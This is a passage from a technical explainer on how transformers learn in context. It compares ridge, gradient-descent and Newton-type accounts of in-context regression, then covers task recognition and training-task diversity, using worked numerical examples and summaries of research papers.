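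Guo and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of several feature functions Φ. The networks still approached the Bayesian error, though less closely than with a single function. In some settings, linear probes indicated that the network performs regression under more than one candidate function, then selects among the results. This resembles the Bayesian method, except that the Bayesian method takes a weighted average of the results instead of selecting among them.

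The agreement depends on the training data. Feder and Urbanke report that Panwar and colleagues (2024) found that transformers track the Bayesian predictor on single function families and on mixtures, but depart from it on functions outside the training families. If training contains only a few weight vectors, the prior is no longer Gaussian, so ridge regression is no longer the Bayesian predictor.

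## Gradient descent and Newton's method as explanations of in-context regression

The ridge formula gives the Bayesian answer to a regression problem, but it requires inverting a matrix, which attention cannot do directly. Gradient descent avoids the inverse by starting from a guess at the weights and repeatedly moving them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.

In the worked example, where Σx² = 6 and Σxy = 9, half the summed squared error has slope 6w − 9. Each gradient descent step with step size 0.1 therefore replaces w with w + 0.1(9 − 6w). Starting from zero, the first three steps give weights of 0.9, 1.26 and 1.404, which approach the least-squares weight of 1.5. Like the ridge estimate, this rule uses the data only through the two moments. The weight after two steps is also close to the ridge estimate of 9/7, or about 1.29.

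That closeness depends on the data. Both methods shrink the least-squares weight, but by factors that depend differently on Σx²:

| Σx² | Ridge with penalty 1 | Two gradient steps of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The methods are hard to tell apart experimentally on contexts like those in the middle rows. But when Σx² is 1, gradient descent has barely moved the weight from zero, and when Σx² is 20, the first step overshoots to twice the correct weight and the second returns it to zero.

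Gradient descent can also compute the ridge estimate itself. Adding the penalty to the loss changes the update rule to w + 0.1(9 − 7w), which gives 0.9, 1.17 and 1.251 in the first three steps and approaches 9/7.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which a single layer of linear attention performs one gradient step. Each context position holds an input and its label, and the query position holds the query and a zero in the label slot. If the starting weight is zero, the layer works as follows:

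1. Every position uses its input as both query and key, so the score between two positions is the product of their inputs.
2. Every context position offers minus its label as the value.
3. Each position multiplies the values by the scores, adds them up, multiplies the total by the step size, and adds the result to its own label slot.

For a query of 2, the scores are 2, 4 and −2 and the values are −2, −3 and 1. Multiplying each score by its value and adding the results gives −18, so with a step size of 0.1 the query's label slot changes from 0 to −1.8. The output layer flips the sign to give a prediction of 1.8, which is 0.9 times the query.

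The same operation at the context positions subtracts the current prediction from each label and leaves the error. A second layer can then take the next step by applying the same weights to these errors:

| After layer | Label slots of the three pairs | Sum of input × label slot | Query's label slot | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, −1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1, 1.2, −0.1 | 3.6 | −1.8 | 0.9 |
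| 2 | 0.74, 0.48, 0.26 | 1.44 | −2.52 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.596, 0.192, 0.404 | 0.576 | −2.808 | 1.404 |

No position stores the implied weight or the moment Σx² = 6. The moment determines how quickly the errors shrink, but each layer applies it implicitly by attending to the inputs again instead of reading a stored value. So a probe for XᵀX could fail on a network that runs this algorithm perfectly.

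### What a trained layer computes

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on contexts of ten noiseless examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with one gradient step whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the trained layer and the gradient step gave nearly identical predictions and implied nearly identical weight vectors.

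The learned parameters also matched the researchers' construction, after correcting for the fact that one matrix in the layer can grow while another shrinks without changing the output. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed parameters had the same loss as either. When inputs are larger than in training, the tuned gradient step is too long, and the errors of the trained layer and gradient descent rise steeply together. A least-squares or ridge solver would not overshoot in this way, so this is good evidence that the layer takes a gradient step.

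Ordinary softmax attention matches gradient descent less closely. A single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step. Adding a second head closed much of the gap, apparently because the two heads can cancel an unwanted constant in the softmax weights. When inputs and labels occupied separate positions, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before performance improved, which suggests it was joining inputs to labels.

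Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved what the best single layer of linear attention computes. They assumed noiseless labels, Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, and independent regression weights with unit variance. For contexts of n examples, their optimum can be rearranged to give the weight vector

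ŵ = ((n + 1)Σ + tr(Σ)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the input variances. This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that the step is longer in some directions than in others. The matrix here is fixed during training and is the same for every context.

The formula looks like ridge regression with XᵀX replaced by (n + 1)Σ, which is close to the average of XᵀX over contexts. The data has no noise, so the penalty instead limits the prediction error when XᵀX differs from its average. For three examples with one-dimensional inputs of unit variance, the formula reduces to Σxy/5. On the worked data this gives a weight of 1.8, above the least-squares weight of 1.5, because Σx² is 6 and its average is 3.

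A single layer of this kind therefore uses only half of the sufficient statistic. It makes the same predictions for the three pairs as for the single pair (1, 9), although their ridge estimates differ. It is also considerably less accurate than least squares. With 20 examples in five dimensions and unit variances, the best layer still has 6/26, or about 23%, of the squared error of always predicting zero, while least squares has no error. This limitation also helps explain why Akyürek and colleagues found that their one-layer transformers resembled a single gradient step.

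Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) reached a similar conclusion for a different data distribution in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. Ahn and colleagues also report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient-based training of one layer of linear attention converges to this optimum.

### Deeper networks do more than repeat the step

Stacking the construction gives one gradient step per layer, but von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with several layers generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. The gap comes from the curvature of the error surface, which is steep in directions where the inputs vary a lot and flat where they vary little. A step short enough to avoid overshooting in the steepest direction makes slow progress in the flattest one. This problem worsens as the condition number of XᵀX, the ratio of its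 largest to its smallest eigenvalue, grows.

The trained networks closely matched a variant called GD++, in which each layer also replaces every input x with (I − γXᵀX)x. This turns an eigenvalue s of XᵀX into s(1 − γs)², so large eigenvalues shrink much more than small ones. For contexts of 25 examples, eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, and the trained network used a γ of about 0.099. Applying the transformation once compresses that range to roughly 0.095 to 1.5, reducing the ratio of largest to smallest from about 80 to 16. This correction uses the XᵀX of the current context, unlike the fixed matrix in the single-layer optimum.

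Theory is less complete for these networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that when the weights have a certain sparse form, the training loss has critical points, or points arbitrarily close to critical, at which every layer takes a gradient step preconditioned by a multiple of Σ⁻¹. Under a looser restriction, the layers at the corresponding points also transform the inputs, as in GD++. They then trained three-layer networks of the restricted form on five-dimensional inputs whose variances differed by a factor of up to 16. The loss approached zero and the learned matrices converged to multiples of Σ⁻¹, while their distance from the matrices for plain gradient descent stayed constant. But the loss can have other critical points, and the theorem does not rule out better solutions.

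Ott (2025) found in *Context Collapse* that even simple cases can depart from textbook algorithms. He studied a two-layer linear transformer with two-dimensional inputs and the same weights in both layers. The best preconditioner only rescales the gradient when the context has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

### Gradient descent in sequence prediction

The experiments so far give the network labelled pairs, which makes regression the obvious thing to learn. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the basic task, each sequence has its own unknown matrix W, and each vector is W times the previous vector, plus noise, so every pair of neighbouring vectors is a regression example. Their mesa-optimisation hypothesis is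 that training on next-token prediction produces a second learning algorithm inside the network, which fits W within the forward pass.

Such an algorithm must first assemble the pairs. In trained seven-layer softmax transformers, a linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered the vector from position 49 almost perfectly, but older vectors poorly. The first layer of a statistical induction head performs the same copying operation. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, so that one observation was no longer enough to predict the next, probes recovered several earlier vectors.

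The later layers then have to perform the regression. Von Oswald and colleagues show how linear attention can approximate the ridge prediction for a query q by computing (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹q over several layers, then combining it with Xᵀy in one last layer. In the worked example with a query of 2 and λ = 1, the target of the first stage is 2/7, or about 0.286. If u starts at 0 and each layer replaces it with u + 0.1(2 − 7u), the first three layers give 0.2, 0.26 and 0.278. Multiplying these by Σxy = 9 gives predictions of 1.8, 2.34 and 2.502, which approach the ridge prediction of 18/7, or about 2.571.

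Gradient descent on the penalised loss gives the same three predictions, because its weights of 0.9, 1.17 and 1.251 are each multiplied by the query of 2. Although one procedure revises the labels and the other revises the query, comparing predictions layer by layer can't tell them apart, so the researchers trained probes for both. In six-layer linear and seven-layer softmax transformers, the next vector and the transformed query (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹q both became easier to decode with depth and with longer contexts. The researchers conclude that the network carries out both procedures at once.

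The second probe comes closer to testing for XᵀX than the probes of Akyürek and colleagues did. But it tests for the product of the inverse and one vector, not the matrix itself, and that product always correlates positively with the query. The improvement in decoding across layers is therefore more informative than success at any one layer.

The errors of three-layer and seven-layer softmax transformers give further support. As context length increased, they fell almost exactly as the errors of three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm did, respectively. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own accuracy, not to imitate the transformer, so the tuning did not force the two to agree.

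They also designed an attention layer, the mesa-layer, that solves the ridge problem exactly. It stores Xᵀy and the inverse of XᵀX + λI and updates both after each example, using the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse. The layer thus carries a sufficient statistic of fixed size from one position to the next. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer softmax transformers, though softmax transformers approached its accuracy as they got deeper. Since ordinary transformers come close without storing such a statistic, low error does not indicate that a network keeps one.

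Von Oswald and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as finding the most probable W under the correct prior, which is only approximately right for their data. Ridge regression assumes that the entries of W are independent Gaussian draws, but the researchers used random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. In one dimension, for example, such a matrix can only be 1 or −1, while a ridge estimate can take any value. An exact Bayesian predictor would use this constraint, so a network whose error only matches that of ridge regression is not fully using it.

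The researchers tested the sequence-trained transformers on a new task, ordinary regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. A network that pairs all neighbours will correctly learn to predict y₁ from x₁, but it will also use y₁ to predict x₂, although the two are unrelated. As this account predicts, the error rose briefly and then fell, and a least-squares predictor that used the same overlapping pairs had the same problem.

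### Newton's method and its rate of convergence

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers converge too quickly for gradient descent. They propose a method closer to iterative Newton, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM

and then multiplies it by Xᵀy to get the weights. Methods of this kind are called second-order because they use the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope. In the worked example S is 6, so M should approach 1/6. Starting from M = 0.1, the rule gives 0.14, 0.1624 and 0.16656. The corresponding weights, next to those of gradient descent, are:

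| Stage | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.404 | 1.4616 |
| 4 | 1.4616 | 1.4990 |

Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by 0.4, while each Newton iteration squares the fraction of error remaining, taking it from 0.4 to 0.16, 0.0256 and 0.0007. Stage 3 of Newton's method therefore matches stage 4 of gradient descent, and stage 4 of Newton's method matches stage 8 of gradient descent. When both methods have the same start, each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match it.

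Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on noiseless regression with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and fitted new output layers to get predictions from each layer. For each layer, they found how many iterations of gradient descent and of Newton's method gave the most similar errors. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. By the last layers, the predictions were essentially those of least squares.

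The researchers ran a harder test with badly conditioned inputs. They set half of the eigenvalues of the input covariance to 100 and the other half to 1, and drew new random eigenvectors for every sequence so that no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as its last layers did on well-conditioned data. A 12-layer network that takes one step per layer can't take 2,000 steps, so plain gradient descent can't explain this model.

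It is much less certain that the network runs Newton's method specifically. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run k iterations of it in k + 8 layers. In their construction, each position stores M times its own input instead of M itself, and attention computes MSM times that input. For the input 2 and M = 0.1, the position holds 0.2, attention computes 0.12, and the new value is 2 × 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.28, which is 0.14 × 2.

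Under this construction, 12 layers would be enough for only four iterations, but the trained network's output matches about 21 iterations. The proof also uses a different kind of attention from the trained network. So the proof shows that fast convergence is possible in principle, but it cannot describe what the trained network does. BFGS, another second-order method, matches the layers about as regularly as Newton's method does, and the researchers claim only that the network approximates some second-order method.

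*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how two layers of linear attention can perform one Newton iteration on any square matrix. It also describes a family of faster methods that raise the remaining error to the third or a higher power at every step. Three Newton iterations raise the error to the eighth power, so a layer that appears to perform three iterations might equally be performing one step of a higher-order method.

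GD++ is also closer to Newton's method than their names suggest. After k steps of plain gradient descent, the weights contain powers of XᵀX only up to about k, whereas Newton's method reaches powers of about 2ᵏ. The GD++ transformation s(1 − γs)² is cubic in s, so the highest power can triple at each layer. Fu and colleagues note a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton by approximating the inverse implicitly. The convergence measurements are therefore strong evidence against plain gradient descent, but not against GD++, the curvature-correcting algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues had already found in deeper networks.

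### A quantity and a procedure

The ridge estimate is a quantity, a particular function of the data. Gradient descent and Newton's method are procedures, and either can compute the ridge estimate if it includes the right penalty and runs for long enough. A network could therefore be Bayesian in its predictions and use gradient steps to get there. The accounts disagree only where a procedure would leave visible traces:

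| Observation | Plain gradient descent | Newton-type method | Ridge estimate, by any procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error by layer | Shrinks by a roughly constant factor | Shrinks faster and faster | Only the final prediction is fixed |
| Badly conditioned inputs | Required layers grow in proportion to the condition number | Required layers grow with its logarithm | Final prediction stays optimal |
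| Very shallow networks | One layer uses only Xᵀy | A few iterations leave a large error | Prediction is already the ridge estimate |

No single explanation fits every network. One layer of linear attention takes a gradient step and misses the Bayesian answer by a wide margin. Twelve softmax layers reach the least-squares answer at a rate that only a method that corrects for curvature can match. A shallow network shouldn't be described as Bayesian, even though the Bayesian prediction minimizes its training loss, because it has too few layers to compute that prediction.

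Akyürek and colleagues found that the best-fitting ridge penalty changes with the noise in the training data, as Bayes' rule requires. Gradient descent and Newton's method do not determine this penalty, so the researcher has to set it by adding it to the loss or choosing when to stop. Most of the evidence on these procedures comes from noiseless data, where the penalty is zero and this difference from the Bayesian account cannot be observed.

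The procedures suggest that the network need not store the data moments. Fu and colleagues found that 12-layer transformers with one attention head per layer could imitate least squares in 20 dimensions with a residual stream of width 32 or 64, but not with a narrower one. Both widths are far below 230, the number of distinct values in the moments, as one would expect if the network attends to the examples again at every layer.

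By contrast, the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained on the same task has to rely on its memory. Its error was much higher, comparable to only five Newton iterations, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. The Bayesian estimate does not depend on the order of the examples, so the LSTM's memory did not hold the full sufficient statistic.

### Layers that choose what to measure

In the accounts above, the layers of a transformer approximate an inverse. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* describes another use of depth, in which the information one layer extracts about the unknown weights determines what the next layer extracts. The theory limits how many numbers each layer may pool from the context, and compares one layer that pools many numbers with several layers that each pool fewer but extract the same total.

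Under a Gaussian prior, several rounds of measurement offer no advantage over one. The posterior covariance in ridge regression does not depend on the labels, so the labels from one round do not affect which measurement would be most useful in the next. Consistent with this, trained one-layer and multi-layer networks reached about the same error.

This is consistent with the results on Newton's method. The theory assumes very many examples whose inputs vary equally in all directions, so XᵀX is known in advance and the model doesn't need to invert it. According to the same work, Bordelon and colleagues found in 2026 that depth does help when the input covariance changes from context to context.

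A tree-shaped prior reverses the result. In the main experiment, the weight vector has 255 coordinates, arranged as the nodes of a binary tree with eight levels. In each context, only the eight coordinates on a single path down from the root are nonzero, and the sign of each determines which branch the path takes next. A deep network can measure the root coordinate in its first layer, use its sign to pick one of the two nodes below, and continue down the tree.

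A one-layer network has to choose all its measurements beforehand. It could measure the sum of all the coordinates on a level, since only one is nonzero, but the sum also includes the noise from all the others. By the theory's estimate, noise hides the path after about three levels with this strategy and after five to six with the adaptive one.

Trained deep networks did better than the best one-layer strategy the researchers could compute, but worse than the simple branch-following strategy. To check the mechanism, the researchers ran an eight-layer network on one context, recorded the keys that selected its measurements, and inserted them while it processed another context. The error rose sharply when the two contexts' paths separated near the root and the insertion began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the paths were similar or the insertion began in a late layer. So the intermediate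 results control what later layers extract.

Here the network represents and uses part of a sufficient statistic. The full statistic in this limit has 255 entries, each the average of one input coordinate times the label. An eight-layer network that pools one number per layer keeps only eight measurements, chosen to retain most of what matters under this prior. The researchers built a special architecture to make the limit exact, but they report that the advantage of depth persists qualitatively in conventional linear and softmax transformers.

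### The claim about pretrained language models

Some researchers have extended the gradient-descent account from regression to language models. According to Fu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2022) concluded from experiments on language tasks that models learning in context behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, while Shen and colleagues (2023) argued that real language models do not learn in context this way.

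The claim is appealing partly because of a mathematical identity. Linear attention is equivalent to applying a temporary weight matrix to the query, where the matrix is a sum of products of values and keys from the context. A gradient step similarly adds a sum of products of errors and inputs to a weight matrix. But the identity holds for every linear attention layer, including an untrained one. The layer performs gradient descent only if its values are the prediction errors of some loss. In the regression experiments, researchers could confirm this from the weights because they knew the loss. For a language model, they would first have to specify which loss the layers reduce.

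Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, since both should move a model towards the same answers when given the same examples. In-context learning also cannot be exactly equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning layer by layer, because in ordinary fine-tuning the change to an early layer depends on errors passed back from later layers, whereas in a forward pass the early layers finish before the later ones begin. A looser equivalence, in which each layer reduces some loss of its own, is still possible. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

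## A limited set of training tasks: recognising the task

In most of the experiments so far, every training sequence came from a new coin, Markov chain or weight vector. A network can also train on a fixed list of K tasks, with each sequence generated by one of them. K is the task diversity of the training data. If K is small, the network can learn the list during training and use the context only to work out which task generated the sequence.

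### The posterior over a list of tasks

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two equally likely Markov chains over the tokens 0 and 1. Chain A repeats the current token with probability 0.8 and chain B with probability 0.5. Each repeat in the context multiplies the odds of chain A by 1.6, and each switch multiplies them by 0.4. The context 0 0 0 1 1 has three repeats and one switch, so the odds are 1.6³ × 0.4, or about 1.64, and the posterior probability of chain A is 0.62. The Bayesian probability of another repeat is 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.69.

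With K chains, let Tₖ(a→b) be the probability that chain k moves from token a to token b. The log-likelihood of chain k is then a sum over the adjacent pairs in the context:

log p(context | k) = log pₖ(first token) + Σ log Tₖ(a→b)

This sum suggests a simple way to compute the posterior. Give each pair (a, b) an embedding λ(a, b), a list of K numbers whose kth entry is log Tₖ(a→b). Let φ be the average of these embeddings over the n pairs in the context. If the chains are equally common in training, Bayes' rule gives

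p(k | context) ∝ pₖ(first token) · exp(nφₖ)

The prediction averages the chains' transition probabilities from the current token, weighted by this posterior. Only the differences between the K log-likelihoods matter, so K − 1 numbers are enough to compute the posterior. For two chains with a vocabulary of ten tokens, one number replaces the 100 pair counts, but with several hundred chains, the pair counts take fewer numbers to store.

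The posterior and the current token also determine the predictions for all later tokens. A statistical induction head computes only one row of frequencies, which is not sufficient here even for predicting the next token, because the other rows are evidence about which chain is generating the sequence.

The formula multiplies φ by n, so the average alone is not enough to compute the posterior. In the example, a context with three repeats and one switch has the same average as one with six repeats and two switches, but the odds of chain A rise from 1.64 in the shorter context to 2.68 in the longer one, and the probability of another repeat rises from 0.69 to 0.72. Attention with equal weights returns an average, so a network that computes the posterior this way also needs the context length. If the embedding marks the first position, the network could get the length from the average itself,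 because that mark would have a weight of about 1/n.

The embedding must also be nonlinear in the two tokens. The context 0 0 1 1 contains two repeats, while 0 1 0 1 contains none. But in both contexts, the first members of the three pairs are two 0s and a 1, and the second members are a 0 and two 1s. An embedding that adds one vector for each member therefore has the same average in both. Attention alone can only add in this way, so a feed-forward network has to combine the two tokens in each pair before the averaging.

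### Four predictors and four phases

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced the task of learning a fixed list of Markov chains and found that trained transformers resemble one of four algorithms. Gibson and colleagues, whose theory of induction heads covers unlimited chains, used the same task to study how the network carries out each algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers with a residual stream of width 64 on K random chains over a ten-token vocabulary. The chains stayed fixed throughout training, and each sequence had up to 256 tokens.

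The transformers were compared with four reference predictors. Two count tokens or pairs of tokens in the context and do not use the list of training chains. The other two recognise which chain on the list produced the context.

| Predictor | What it takes from the context | Probability that token j follows token i |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram counting | How often each token occurred | (count of j + 1)/(n + 10) |
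| Bigram counting | What followed each i | (count of i→j + 1)/(count of i + 10) |
| Unigram recognition | A posterior over the K chains based on token frequencies | Average of Tₖ(i→j) under that posterior |
| Bigram recognition | A posterior over the K chains based on pairs | Average of Tₖ(i→j) under that posterior |

Bigram recognition is the Bayesian prediction for the training data, and bigram counting is the one for sequences from newly drawn chains. Recognition needs much less context than counting. With 128 chains, recognition comes close to its best performance after about 100 tokens, while counting becomes comparable only at around 10,000.

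During training, the network's predictions moved from one reference predictor to another. They matched unigram counting early on at almost every K, and what followed depended on the number of chains:

- **Below about 94 chains,** the network moved to unigram recognition and then gradually to bigram recognition. It never predicted well on new chains.
- **Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000,** it jumped to bigram counting and predicted well on new chains. With enough further training, it drifted to bigram recognition and lost that ability.
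- **Above about 7,000,** Gibson and colleagues expect the network to stay with bigram counting indefinitely.

The drift in the middle range is an example of transient generalisation, which researchers had already observed in other tasks. While the network uses bigram counting, it keeps a statistic that is sufficient for random chains in general but not for its training distribution.

The attention patterns changed along with the predictions. In both bigram phases, the first layer attended to the previous token. The second layer showed the induction-head pattern during bigram counting but spread its attention over the whole sequence during bigram recognition.

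### The task-recognition circuit

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit for bigram recognition by cutting connections one at a time, as they had for the induction head. The computation follows the derivation above closely:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous token to each position.
2. The first feed-forward network turns each pair of tokens into an embedding.
3. The second attention layer averages these embeddings over the context. The researchers call the result a task vector.
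4. The second feed-forward network combines the task vector with the current token to produce the prediction.

To test whether the network uses the task vector, the researchers ran a network trained on 128 chains on two sets of sequences. They recorded the task vector, which is the second attention layer's output, on the first set and inserted it while the network processed the second. The predictions then matched those of a Bayesian predictor that infers the chain from the first sequence but takes the current token from the second. A similar swap worked for unigram recognition, where the first attention layer produces the task vector.

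This is strong evidence that the network's information about the task passes through this vector. But the swap would work equally well if the vector held the pair frequencies and the second feed-forward network worked out the chain from them. Gibson and colleagues therefore looked at what the vector encodes.

They estimated the mutual information between the task vector and the chain's identity, which measures how much information the vector contains about which chain produced the sequence. With K chains, it can't exceed log₂K bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. The estimate rose towards this limit during training, so the task vector came to distinguish the chains better, though a vector that encoded accurate pair frequencies would also identify the chain.

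Linear decoding gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained one decoder to identify the chain from the task vector and another to recover the pair frequencies. Because the two quantities overlap, a vector built for one also reveals something about the other. They therefore built two sets of reference vectors, one optimised for identifying the chain and the other for recovering the frequencies. If the task vector encodes the posterior, it should identify the chain better than the frequency-optimised vectors do. It did when K was small enough for the network's width. At every width and K tested, it revealed less about the pair frequencies than the chain-optimised vectors did.

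Gibson and colleagues conclude that the task vector represents the posterior over tasks. A decoder trained to identify the chain does best by outputting the posterior, so decoding is a suitable test of this claim. For larger K, however, the decoding results don't clearly favour either quantity. A vector of width 64 can't hold 128 separate log-likelihoods, so the network must compress them. Their formula for the circuit also omits the context length, so the formula can't be exactly Bayesian unless the average somehow contains that length.

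The same circuit can also count. A reduced model with no induction head predicted as well as bigram counting on new chains when its task vector had about 100 or more dimensions, one for each possible pair, and training covered very many chains. The vector then has to carry statistics for the whole transition matrix. Finding a circuit that averages over pairs is therefore not enough to show that a network recognises tasks from a list.

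### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold, near 94 chains, by which of two circuits develops faster. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but a circuit that recognises chains takes longer to form as their number grows. Suppose the output is a weighted average of the two circuits' predictions. Training shifts weight to the circuit that currently predicts better. The other circuit then affects the output less, so it receives a smaller gradient and develops more slowly. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

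The results near the threshold fit this account. The 64 networks trained on 94 chains differed only in their random seeds, but they split into two groups. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps.

A more direct test slowed the induction head's formation by reducing the gradient on previous-token attention to a tenth, without changing the network's computation. The threshold roughly doubled even though the network's capacity was the same, so capacity alone can't determine it.

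The researchers also sped up recognition by giving the second feed-forward network the true identity of the chain. This raised the threshold about tenfold, again as the race account predicts. This change is a less clean test of speed, because the network no longer has to infer the chain.

### The limit near 7,000 chains

The upper threshold is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the network took, after it began counting bigrams, to reach a training loss below what bigram counting can achieve, which requires some memorisation. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, it is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and infinite at 7,000. They also measured the fraction of chains on which the network beats bigram counting by a clear margin. This fraction starts to fall at around 256 chains, and a straight line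 through the later values reaches zero at about 5,000.

They attribute the limit to capacity, and the number of weights makes this plausible. Each chain has 90 free transition probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the network's weight matrices contain only about 91,000 entries. Exact memorisation should fail well before the threshold, which fits the gradual fall in the fraction of memorised chains.

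In the reduced model, removing one hidden layer from the network that decodes the task vector lowered the threshold about tenfold, but changing the depth of the network that embeds the pairs made little difference. The threshold also rose steeply with the width of the task vector. These results suggest that telling the chains apart is easier than storing and retrieving their transition probabilities.

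### Regression with a fixed list of weight vectors

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies linear regression tasks. Training used only K tasks, whose weight vectors w₁, …, w_K were drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The inputs had eight dimensions, the noise variance σ² was 0.25, and each sequence had 16 examples.

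The Bayesian prediction for this training distribution uses a weighted average of the listed vectors. The log weight of wᵢ is minus its summed squared error divided by 2σ², which can be written as

(2wᵢᵀXᵀy − wᵢᵀXᵀXwᵢ)/(2σ²) + constant

where the constant is the same for every task. So the data moments XᵀX and Xᵀy are still sufficient, as they were for ridge regression, but the network has to combine them differently. In the earlier worked example, with Σx² = 6, Σxy = 9 and a noise variance of 1, suppose the only possible weights are −1, 0.5 and 2. Their log weights are −12, 3.75 and 6. The posterior probability of 2 is then about 0.90, and the average weight is 1.86, compared with a ridge estimate of 1.29.

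With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of this finite-list predictor. The transformer was as accurate as possible on the training tasks but poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than the finite-list predictor's did. At 32,768 tasks, it performed as well as ridge regression even on new weight vectors, while the finite-list predictor still did much worse on them.

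The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below this threshold, more sequences moved the network away from ridge regression and towards the finite-list predictor. Above it, they moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the finite-list predictor would have had a lower training loss. A smaller network showed the same reversal between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold only about doubled each time the number of input dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

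Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found similar generalisation to whole families of functions. Each family used ten of 55 possible products of inputs, which allows about 29 billion families. Networks were trained on at most 5,000 of these, and those trained on enough families eventually did as well on new families as on the training ones.

### Capacity and training time

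Raventós and colleagues call the high-diversity behaviour non-Bayesian because the network departs from the best predictor for its training distribution. One objection is that the network lacks the capacity to memorise so many tasks. To test a version of this objection, they built a predictor that replaces each point in the finite prior with a Gaussian cloud, as if the network had stored every task imprecisely. They chose the clouds' width to give the best results on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this predictor.

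So blurred memories of every task don't explain the result. But the test doesn't cover the possibility that a network memorises some tasks and not others, as Gibson and colleagues observed for Markov chains. The main network probably had room to store every task, since it had roughly 1.6 million weights and 32,768 vectors of eight numbers contain about 262,000 values. Comparing the context with that many vectors in eight layers may be harder than storing them.

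Larger networks tend to memorise more. Raventós and colleagues found that making their small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, though widening their larger network made no difference. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many Markov chains before bigram counting appeared. A capacity limit could explain these results, but so could a race in which larger networks memorise faster.

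Another reply is that training stopped too early. Panwar and colleagues repeated the regression experiment and followed the networks throughout training. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the networks first matched ridge regression on new tasks, then moved away from it towards the finite-list predictor. A network above the threshold might do the same if it trained for longer.

Raventós and colleagues had tested this by training the small network four times as long, and the threshold didn't move. They also recorded when each network came closest to ridge regression. For up to 1,024 tasks, the time to reach this point grew roughly as K^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks should make it only about 1.9 times as long. Above 1,024 tasks, however, the distance to ridge regression fell throughout training. This is good evidence that the dynamics change, but a finite run can't rule out that the distance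 would eventually rise again.

### Simplicity as a prior over predictors

In an appendix to *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar and colleagues speculate that networks may generalise before they memorise because they are biased towards simple solutions. In their account, a list of tasks takes longer to describe as it grows, while the description of the Gaussian distribution behind it stays short. A network with this bias would learn ridge regression before memorising a long list.

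This preference operates during training. Deora and colleagues observed a different preference, for simpler Markov chains within a context, which came from Bayesian averaging over the training mixture. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of waves and also found that any preference within a context came from the training data. The networks favoured low frequencies on short contexts only when low frequencies were more common in training.

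Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the simplicity argument into a formula. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, which uses the list of training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which uses the distribution behind it. After N training steps, the log odds of the memorising predictor are

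γN^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

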